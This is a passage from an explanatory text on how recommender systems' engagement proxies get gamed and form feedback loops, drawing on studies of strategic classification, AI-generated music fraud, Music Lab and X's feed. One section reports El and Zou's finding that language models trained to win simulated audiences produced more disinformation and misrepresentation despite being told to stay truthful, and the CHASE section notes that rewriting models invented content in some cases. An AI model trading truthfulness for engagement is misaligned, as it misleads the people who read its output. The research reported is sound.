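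Kuaishou's system files each failed experiment by cause, objective and affected group, so that it can inform later proposals. Filing waivers the same way would show which guardrail is waived most often. The board could then check whether that guardrail's margin is too strict or whether teams keep finding gains that harm what it protects.

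## Planning for people who exploit the metric

Floors and guardrails limit what the operator's own system sacrifices to raise the proxy. Creators, advertisers and spammers also respond to the proxy, because a high place in a feed or search result brings them money or attention. Once they learn what a scoring rule rewards, they will change what they post, so a rule that works well on today's posts will have to score different ones.

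*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might use it to choose applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The paper treats this as a game in which the operator publishes a rule, and people then change what they submit if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The operator tries to find the rule that works best after those changes.

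### How the best threshold moves

Suppose a video platform wants to promote videos with a quality of at least 50, where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. It promotes every video that scores at least 50. At first each score equals the video's quality, so the platform promotes exactly the videos it wants to. Promotion is worth €100 to a creator, who can raise the score in two ways. Tricks such as a misleading title cost €5 per point and leave quality unchanged. Better editing costs €10 per point and raises quality as much as it raises the score.

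Tricks are cheaper, so creators will buy up to 20 points of them. Every video with a quality above 30 now reaches the threshold, and 20 of every 70 promoted videos are below the platform's standard. The platform can correct this by raising the threshold:

new threshold = quality standard + value of promotion / cost of a point = 50 + 100/5 = 70

| Cheapest way to gain a point | Threshold | Starting quality of promoted videos | Share of them below 50 in the end | Average spending by creators who respond |
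|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 to 100 | 0% | €0 |
| Tricks at €5 | 50 | 30 to 100 | 29% | €50 |
| Tricks at €5 | 70 | 50 to 100 | 0% | €50 |
| Editing at €10 | 50 | 40 to 100 | 0% | €50 |

The higher threshold restores accuracy but harms good creators. Anyone with a video between 50 and 70 now has to use tricks to be promoted, so an honest creator with a 60 gets no promotion. In the last row, the platform has instead made tricks cost €20 a point, perhaps by checking whether viewers finish the video. Creators between 40 and 50 then improve their videos, and the best threshold is 50 again.

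*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds much the same in a model where manipulation may fail. Moving the threshold changes which people manipulate and which improve, but the pattern depends only on how much effort each option takes and how effective it is. People just below the threshold choose manipulation, which is risky but takes less effort than the certain route of improving. If improvement takes enough effort, everyone who responds manipulates.

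A single threshold also works badly when creators face different costs. Leaving editing aside, suppose half of them pay €5 a point for tricks and half pay €10. Any threshold from 60 to 70 then misclassifies 5 per cent of all videos, and no threshold does better.

### Bait, fake plays and mass production

*Engagement bait* is content that asks for or provokes reactions, such as a post telling readers to comment "yes" if they love their mother. Twitter's 2023 formula gave one reply the same weight as 54 likes, so an author could raise a post's score by giving up 50 likes to provoke one reply. Publishers also adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula. *Clickbait* uses a title or thumbnail that promises more than the item delivers. *Fake engagement* comes from bots or from people paid to click, follow or play. Generative AI has made it cheap to produce large numbers of items that can collect such engagement.

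The French music service Deezer publishes figures on the last two. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), a company announcement, reports that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. Deezer licenses its detection tool to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures can't include tracks that the tool misses.

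Some AI music reaches listeners without their noticing. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data shows that 57 per cent of people have some. A study covered in Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) counted all music released in July 2026 that used AI, not just fully generated tracks.

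### Repeated rewriting for an AI ranker

Publishers now also compete for mentions in AI answers. They edit their content to make AI systems more likely to cite it, a practice called *generative engine optimisation*. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when many publishers do this repeatedly. They ran the simulation for 20 rounds, using 20 queries in each of six domains and 5 to 10 competing documents per query.

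In each round, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents. A statistical model then compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and density of citations, and identified the five most strongly associated with a top-tenth ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29 per cent of the lower-ranked documents to bring those five features closer to the top tenth's average, with instructions to preserve the facts. Every five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Using a different company's model for each role reduced the risk that the judge would favour text written by a model from the same company.

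The researchers measured the rank correlation between a document's quality and its closeness to the winners' profile. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at start (1 to 5) | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
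| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in every domain, by 0.068 on average, but stayed positive. Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. So the features that led to high ranks, which had predicted quality only weakly from the start, became worse predictors of it, although the documents didn't necessarily get worse. The decline was also uneven. In news, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so the size of the fall depends partly on when the simulation stopped.

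Two controls tested whether the ranking caused the decline. The first switched off rewriting in retail and debate. The documents stayed as similar to each other as before, which confirms only that ranking alone doesn't alter them. The second, more informative control kept the rewriting but aimed it at randomly chosen features. The correlation then changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This supports the view that pursuing rank caused most of the decline. But the second control had only three runs per domain, and in debate its correlation started at 0.009, so there was little correlation to lose.

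Other checks were reassuring. When the ranker wrote answers with citations, a cited document outranked an uncited one about 85 per cent of the time, so rank was a fair stand-in for visibility. Three people's ratings of 60 documents had a correlation of 0.58 with the AI judge's. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in 3.4 per cent. But in a variant of the debate test with a constant 30 per cent chance of rewriting, the correlation appears to have ended at about −0.05. The simulation also kept the ranker fixed and gave publishers cleaner information than they would have in practice.

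### Language models trained to win an audience

A developer can also train a model to write whatever an audience prefers, rather than edit documents to suit a ranker. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who chose between two messages at a time, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages. In a version called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

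The paper's abstract links a 7.5 per cent "engagement boost" to 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The boost means that, 57.5 per cent of the time, the simulated audience preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's. Disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains and harms from different training methods or models, whereas the table pairs results from the same model and method.

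| Task and model | Training | Win rate against original model | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winning messages only | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

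The increase in the sales row is smaller than the variation between repeated checks, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Still, harm rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention a material.

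The pattern was weaker with a second simulated audience, which had demographic profiles instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to real people, but their feedback might have trained the models differently. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts.

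### Making exploitation cost more

A signal is most useful when it is harder to fake than to earn. Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Spammers can easily change the number of words or capital letters, but gaining followers is hard, and removing a link may defeat the purpose of the spam. The researchers roughly estimated how hard each of 15 features was to change, then simulated spammers who adapted to the filter. A filter designed around these estimates beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimates were partly wrong.

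The weights in a score also influence what creators spend money on. Suppose €10 of editing raises both clicks and completed views by one point, while €10 spent on a misleading thumbnail raises clicks by two points and leaves completed views unchanged. If clicks have weight *w* and completed views have weight 1 − *w*, editing adds 1 to the score and the thumbnail adds 2*w*. Editing is the better investment whenever clicks have less than half the weight. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove that if any reasonable rule can encourage a given kind of effort, a linear one can too. So if no set of weights makes honest work the better investment, a more complicated formula won't help, and the operator needs a better signal.

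Signals that are hard to fake often take time to build up, so they put newcomers at a disadvantage. For example, a new creator has few followers, however good their work is.

*Rate limits* cap how much one account can post or react in a given time. With a limit of 20 tracks a day, someone who uploads 10,000 tracks a day would need 500 accounts. The limit would also slow down a record label releasing its back catalogue, and it achieves little if new accounts are free to create.

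Penalties have the same weakness. Suppose tricks that cost €40 win a promotion worth €100, and the platform catches one cheat in five and withholds the promotion. A cheat still expects to gain 0.8 × 100 − 40 = €40. Being caught must cost a further €200 to remove that gain, since 0.2 × 200 = 40. A new account is worth almost nothing, but one with years of good standing may be worth far more than €200. *Account reputation*, which gives more reach to accounts with a good record, therefore makes penalties more effective. It also protects established creators from competition and gives people a reason to buy or steal old accounts.

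False alarms limit how harsh a penalty can be. Suppose 200 of 10,000 creators cheat and the platform catches 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,800, it punishes 98 honest creators. When the evidence is weak, the platform can withhold the reward for suspected cheating and leave the account open. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, and it keeps AI-generated tracks on the service but doesn't recommend them.

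In July 2026 Deezer began deleting AI tracks that had fake plays or no listeners for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Some of these tracks may have had no listeners because Deezer never recommended them.

### Secret, random and public rules

Many operators keep their formula secret to make gaming harder. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can work out much of a rule from its results, though they accept that some classifiers may need it. In CHASE, the simulated publishers learned to game the formula from the rankings alone.

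Secrecy also harms honest people who guess wrong. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate an unpublished rule from examples. On the video platform, a creator with a quality of 55 who thinks the threshold is 60, when it is really 70, will spend €25 on tricks and still fall short. Changing the rule frequently can make old tricks obsolete, but it also forces honest creators to relearn what works and makes it harder for the operator to compare results over time. If the system retrains on manipulated data, even a new model can still reward the old tricks.

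Another option is to make promotion partly random, an idea that *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) explores. Suppose the chance of promotion rises steadily from zero at a score of 40 to certainty at 60. Each extra point in that range then raises the chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth €5, no more than it costs to gain a point through tricks. Creators therefore have no reason to use tricks, and the platform can publish the rule. But the platform misjudges 5 per cent of videos on average, because it promotes some weak videos and passes over some good ones.

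Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, offer a less obvious argument for transparency. In their model, creators put effort into both quality and tricks, and users skip anything that isn't worth their time. Users tolerate more tricks in better content, so quality and tricks tend to rise together. The researchers also found this pattern in Twitter data. They prove that average quality can fall when tricks become harder to carry out. Publishing the formula should make tricks easier, so it could raise quality.

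Suppose a plain video is worth 1 to a viewer, each unit of quality adds 1 and each unit of tricks subtracts 1. Viewers watch if the total is at least zero, so a creator chasing engagement adds one more unit of tricks than of quality. If each unit of quality costs 1 unit of money and tricks are free, a creator with 11 units of money can buy 11 units of quality and add 12 of tricks. If each unit of tricks costs half a unit of money, the same budget covers only 7 units of quality and 8 of tricks.

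But viewers gain nothing from the extra quality in this example, because the tricks cancel it out and the video is still worth zero to them. They would do better with random recommendations, because creators would have no reason to add tricks, and a plain video is worth 1 to viewers. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can be worse for users than random recommendation. Their model assumes that users can judge content before consuming it, but clickbait prevents this.

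Making tricks slightly harder may therefore reduce quality, but making them so hard that honest work is the easier way to gain engagement removes the reason to use them. Operators can publish what the score rewards and keep the details of fraud detection private. Creators who know that completed views count can make better videos, but knowing which patterns of plays trigger an investigation mainly helps people who sell fake plays.

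### When coordinated users improve recommendations

Users sometimes organise to change what a recommender shows to others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people in which 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some campaigns ask users to support creators whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

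A small group of users can have a large effect on what a system recommends. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist, using a recommendation model that Deezer had used, retrained on public Spotify playlists. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist did little. Placing it just before a popular song, or just after a rare one, taught the model to recommend it in a specific context. With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations reached up to 25 times its share of the training playlists. Even when the group controlled more than 3 per cent of playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the song's recommendations displaced a song that would have been relevant.

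Fedorova and colleagues explain how such campaigns can help users with unusual tastes. A recommender with limited data learns only the strongest patterns in people's ratings, so it may show popular items to a minority who would prefer something else. If enough mainstream users also interact with a niche item, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the system to learn. If mainstream users do this too much, the system treats them as members of the minority and their own recommendations get worse. The platform can also benefit from more accurate recommendations and more engagement.

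In a test on data from the book site Goodreads, simulated campaigns for ten niche books considerably improved recommendations for the readers they targeted and barely changed overall accuracy. But the campaigns involved 80 per cent of the users who mainly read popular books, far more than an organiser could expect to recruit.

A company could use the playlist method with 60 fake accounts as easily as fans could with real ones, so evidence of coordination isn't enough to justify a penalty. The operator can check whether the accounts belong to real people and whether listeners outside the group finish and save the song when the system recommends it. If they do, the campaign has filled a gap in the system's data and shouldn't be penalised.

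## Finding and breaking self-reinforcing feedback loops

A feedback loop can turn a few lucky early clicks into lasting popularity, without the kind of campaign that simulated fans needed to make a recommendation model promote a little-known song.

### Three loops

The most direct loop arises because engineers retrain each model on users' reactions to what the previous one showed them. A post that nobody saw has no clicks, and a model that treats a missing click as a lack of interest will keep the post hidden. De Pasquale and colleagues call this problem *exposure bias*. Because popular items generate most of the data, it contributes to *popularity bias*, a tendency to recommend those items more often than users' tastes justify. A similar loop can disadvantage groups of users. If a model predicts a group's tastes badly, members of that group get poor recommendations, use the service less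 and so supply less data for the next model.

Another loop forms when the system recommends an account or a genre, users follow the account or develop a taste for the genre, and their later choices seem to confirm that the recommendation was right. This can happen without retraining, because a new follow changes even a chronological feed.

The last of the three loops comes from creators, who adapt to what gets reach and so shift the pool of candidates towards whatever the system has rewarded. A team that deletes its old click data and trains a new model from scratch still has to choose from that pool.

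Fixing one loop can leave others running. For instance, better training data won't make users unfollow accounts that an earlier model recommended.

### A stable model need not be a good one

A model inside a feedback loop can predict very accurately because it helps cause what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition early enough to prevent it.

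One of the examples in the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin, works equally well with football clips. Suppose viewers have a 60 per cent chance of finishing a clip when the feed is neutral about football. When the model predicts more than 50 per cent, the feed promotes football and viewers get more used to it:

actual chance = 0.6 + 0.3 × (predicted chance − 0.5)

The first model learns from the neutral feed and predicts 60 per cent. Once that model is live, the actual chance rises to 63 per cent, so the next model predicts 63, and so on.

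| Model | Predicted chance | Actual chance once live | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Second | 63% | 63.9% | 0.2308 |
| Third | 63.9% | 64.2% | 0.2299 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Lowest error | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

Retraining leads to the model in the fourth row, which is *performatively stable*. No other model would predict better on the data this one produces, so further retraining changes nothing. The model in the last row is *performatively optimal*, which means it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it produces. It overestimates viewers' interest in football, but this pushes their behaviour further from an even split, which makes them easier to predict.

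An operator who compares the stable model's predictions with outcomes will find no fault in it, although the feed has created part of the habit the model predicts. The optimal model is best only at prediction, and it steers viewers even more. Neither row shows whether viewers benefit from watching more football. Prediction error is also a proxy, and a team that minimises it inside a feedback loop rewards the system for making people predictable.

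Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions the stable and optimal models are close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that in general a stable model can be far from optimal. A team therefore can't assume that its model is good just because it has stopped changing.

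### Two equally good videos

Chance alone can decide where a loop settles. Suppose two equally good videos start with one click each. The system shows each visitor one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its past clicks, and the visitor always clicks on it. If the first visitor sees video A, A leads by two clicks to one, and the next visitor sees A with probability 2/3. After two visitors the score is 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with probability 1/3. Every possible score remains equally likely after any number of visitors.

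Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run A's share of the clicks settles at a fixed value, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the proof that this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. So there is a one in ten chance that one of the videos ends up with more than 95 per cent of the clicks, and an even chance that one ends up with more than 75 per cent. Collecting more data doesn't correct the imbalance. If A happens to get 800 of the first 1,000 clicks, its final share will probably be between 77 and 83 per cent, even though users like both videos equally.

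The result of a feedback loop depends on how steeply exposure rises with clicks (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023, *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*).

| Exposure is proportional to | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| The square root of clicks | Each video gets half |
| Clicks | Any split is equally likely |
| The square of clicks | One video gets all but a limited number of clicks |

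If two videos start with one click each, and the chance of getting the next click is proportional to the square of a video's clicks so far, a video that leads by 2–1 gets the next click with a probability of 4/5, and one that leads by 3–1 with a probability of 9/10. The video that the first visitor clicks has a 54 per cent chance of getting every later click too. Even if one video is more attractive, the worse one can take over by chance.

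A feed can easily end up in the bottom row, because a small lead in clicks can lift a post from third place to first, which may increase its exposure disproportionately. Making exposure grow slightly less than proportionally with clicks offers little protection in practice. If exposure follows clicks to the power of 0.9, the videos approach equal shares, but the total number of clicks must grow about a thousandfold to halve an imbalance.

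### The Music Lab experiment

Real markets run only once, so nobody can normally check whether a hit would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market eight times in parallel. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

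The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group that saw only the names of bands and songs. They used this group's downloads to measure each song's quality. Everyone else went into one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, each world listed its songs by number of downloads, so the list worked like a very simple recommender. Each world had about 700 participants per experiment.

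In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Quality therefore mattered more than in the example with two equal videos, but not enough to determine most songs' rank.

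Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment. Sorting the list by popularity probably explains the difference, but the researchers ran the experiments one after the other and recruited differently for each. Women and girls made up 36 per cent of participants in the first and 74 per cent in the second. The comparison between the worlds and the independent group doesn't have this weakness.

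A follow-up study, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested the effect of a false popularity signal. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and let 12,207 people continue from there. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole.

### What X's algorithm left behind

Music Lab shows how a display of past choices affects the next choice, but each person took part only once. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment on how a feed changes its users over time. In the summer of 2023, the researchers, working independently of X, randomly assigned active users in the United States to the site's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, 85 per cent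 said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The middle columns of the table cover participants who started on the chronological feed.

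| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on, in points | Effect of switching off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
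| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching on had statistically significant effects on engagement and political attitudes, but switching off did not. Switching on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification, hostility between supporters of the two parties, and well-being did not change measurably in either direction. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching off, since that comparison had 3,759 people and the other only 1,206.

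To find the cause, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts some participants would see in each feed. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and that of liberal posts by 1.0 point. It showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, these follows also changed what people would see without the algorithm. Their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

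This helps explain the asymmetry. Switching the algorithm off removes its ranking but not the follows it prompted, so users keep seeing many of the same accounts. These lasting follows may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on attitudes from replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones.

The explanation isn't conclusive, because participants had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who had picked the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may differ in ways nobody measured, such as their desire for control. The shift in attitudes seems to come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats. The results cover only one platform in one period, and they don't show whether the algorithm favoured conservative posts because of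 engagement or for some other reason.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. Follows break that assumption because those made under one version of a feed still affect users after the company returns to an older version. An operator therefore can't measure what an algorithm has done to people just by switching it off for existing users. A better comparison needs new users who have never had it.

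### Whether loops narrow what people consume

Recommenders can steer people away from the same few hits, so they do not inevitably concentrate viewing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), by Aridor, Chou and colleagues, reports that improvements to Netflix's recommender had this effect. In an experiment covering 8,559,252 people, Netflix kept some subscribers on a frozen version of the recommender for 60 days in early 2025, while others received every update.

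The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of all plays and adding the squares. Two titles with half the plays each give 0.5, and a split of 95 to 5 gives about 0.9. With the updates, this measure fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. The most popular 5 per cent of titles lost share, mainly to moderately popular ones, while the less popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. People also watched 1.2 per cent more distinct titles and 0.37 per cent more hours.

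Aridor and colleagues explain this through popularity bias. When a system has too little data to know whether a user will like a lesser-known title, it recommends a popular one instead. A better model can infer more from the same data, so it does this less often. But even a better model has too little data on the least popular titles to recommend them more.

The experiment compares two versions of a recommender, so it doesn't show what consumption would look like without one. Sixty days may also be too short for tastes to change. All six researchers worked for Netflix. The experiment does show that popularity bias depends partly on the quality of the model and can be reduced without lowering engagement.

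Earlier studies had reported a *diversity paradox*, in which recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's consumption more concentrated. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) examined it with a simulation based on real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. The simulation ran eight recommendation algorithms for two simulated years, retrained them every month and varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always.

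By the end of the two years, the more often Last.fm users followed recommendations, the more evenly they spread their listening. The effect on Amazon was similar but weaker. Across the whole Amazon population, however, purchases usually became more concentrated. For one algorithm, the Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is complete concentration) rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm the collective change was small, and one simple algorithm that recommends items similar to past choices brought new listeners to niche artists.

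Barlacchi and colleagues also followed the same simulated users over time and found that individual diversity fell steadily, whatever share of recommendations users followed. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. That goes too far, because diversity fell even when users followed no recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 80 per cent of their options were items that were already popular or that they had bought before. The simulation gives good reason to track diversity over time, but the decline may come largely from how the researchers modelled people.

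### Why a fixed dataset cannot reveal a loop

Teams usually test a new model by hiding some past clicks and checking how well the model predicts them. Suppose the log from the two equally good videos contains 95 clicks on A and 5 on B. A model that always recommends A matches 95 per cent of the clicks, while one that shows each video half the time matches 50 per cent, so the model that continues the loop scores higher.

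The operator can't uncover the mistake by analysing this log more cleverly. Pemantle's survey explains that, given the final share, the clicks in Pólya's urn behave exactly like independent tosses of a weighted coin. A log with 80 per cent of clicks on A therefore looks just like one from users who prefer A by four to one. To tell the two apart, the operator needs to know what happens when the system shows something else, which the log doesn't record. Testing a model on a fixed dataset also misses how live users would respond to it and so change the data it learns from next.

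Most research still tests models only on offline data and never updates them. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies did this. Their own search began with 347 papers and found only 24 that had tested a remedy for this kind of feedback loop with retraining or on live users.

A random boost is a more direct way to find a loop. The operator picks half of a day's new posts at random, gives each of them 100 extra views and then leaves them alone. Because the choice is random, the two halves are equally good on average. If the boosted posts still get 30 per cent more daily views a week later, early luck has a lasting effect, whereas if the gap closes, it matters little. The test takes only a few views and requires no theory of what users want, but it detects only loops that run through individual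 posts. To find changes in taste, the operator has to compare what people follow and search for, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

### Breaking the loop and what it costs

*Randomised exploration* means showing some items by chance rather than by score. In theory a tiny amount is enough. Pemantle describes an urn in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, and even this small correction eventually brings the shares to one half. But "eventually" can be a very long time. In the example with two videos, the imbalance shrinks as follows if some visitors see a random video and the system keeps adding all clicks together:

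| Share of visitors who see a random video | Growth in total clicks needed to halve the imbalance |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10³⁰ times |
| 10% | 1,024 times |
| 20% | 32 times |
| 50% | 4 times |

The operator learns much more from the same exploration by analysing the random views separately. If A has 95 per cent of the first 1,000 clicks and 10 per cent of the next 1,000 visitors see a random video, A's share of all clicks will still be about 92 per cent. But its share among the 100 or so random views will be 50 per cent, give or take 5 points, which reveals the error immediately.

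Exploration slightly reduces the value users get. If a ranked post is worth 5 to them and a random one 3, giving one place in twenty to random posts lowers the average to 4.9, a loss of 2 per cent. The bigger difficulty is the number of views needed. If the click rate is 1 per cent, an estimate from 100 views of a post has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and even 1,000 views only reduce it to 0.3 points. A platform with a million new posts a day would need a billion random views to measure each post's click rate with that precision. It can save views by randomising only among posts with similar scores, but then it will never discover a good post that the model rates very low.

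The best time to explore is early, before a lead builds up. If both videos get equal exposure until each has 100 clicks, and only then compete for views, A's final share will be between 43 and 57 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. Without that start, the range is 2.5 to 97.5 per cent.

*Correction for unequal exposure* changes how the model counts clicks by dividing each one by the probability that the system would show the item. Suppose the system shows a visitor item A with a probability of 0.9 and item B with a probability of 0.1, and one in ten people click on whichever they see. After 1,000 visitors, A has about 90 clicks and B about 10. The corrected count is about 100 for both, which is right because people are equally likely to click on either item when they see it. Corrected counts are noisier for items shown less often, with a standard error of about 10 for A and 31 for B. A single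 click on an item with a one in a thousand chance of exposure would count as 1,000, so teams often cap the weights and accept some of the old bias. The system must also record each probability when it shows the item, and the method cannot correct for items whose probability was zero.

Clicks need a separate correction for position, because users may not notice a post far down the page. To measure this effect, the operator can swap neighbouring posts at random for a small share of users. If the same posts get clicks from 6 per cent of users when shown first and 3 per cent when shown second, a click in second place should count double.

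A *slice of traffic free of the model's influence* goes further, because the model doesn't affect any part of the list. For example, one per cent of requests might return eligible posts in random order. The team can then test every new model on the clicks from this slice, which avoids rewarding a model for agreeing with its predecessor. These lists will be worse than normal ones, and people who get them for months may leave, as in the trials of chronological feeds. Spreading the slice across all users, one request at a time, makes it barely noticeable. But then every user has also seen the normal feed, so the slice can't show how the feed changes tastes. To measure that, the operator needs to give random lists to a fixed group of new users, more of whom may leave. Neither version removes the creators' loop, since everyone still chooses from the same pool of posts.

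Another option, drawn from Music Lab, is to divide users into several groups and train a separate model on each group's data. If a post is a hit in one group and goes unnoticed in another, much of its success is due to luck. Each model would have less data, so a small service would struggle to do this, and a large one might do it only for occasional audits.

*Simulation before launch* exposes no real users to harm and can cover years of retraining in days. It can also test whether the other remedies last. Stoecker and colleagues report that some fixes work at first but fail after many rounds of retraining. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that a one-time correction leaves the loop in place, which can bring the disparity back. However, simulated users behave as the simulation's designers assume. A team should therefore always include a run in which simulated users ignore the recommender.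 Any drift in that run comes from the assumptions about users, so only the difference between it and the other runs is evidence about the recommender.

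## Testing whether a running system still serves its users

Simulations can't reveal a problem that their designers left out, so an operator also has to test the live system. The table lists four tests, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Result that suggests decoupling | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare trends | The proxy rises while an independent measure stalls or falls | A change in who uses the service |
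| Survey users about items they saw | Top-scoring items get no better ratings than those below them | The wording, and who answers |
| Audit the feed against a neutral one | Users engage more with the system's choices but don't value them more | The neutral feed has biases of its own |
| Keep a long-run holdout | The current version wins on the proxy but loses on retention or survey answers | Both groups draw on the same pool of posts |

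### Comparing trends

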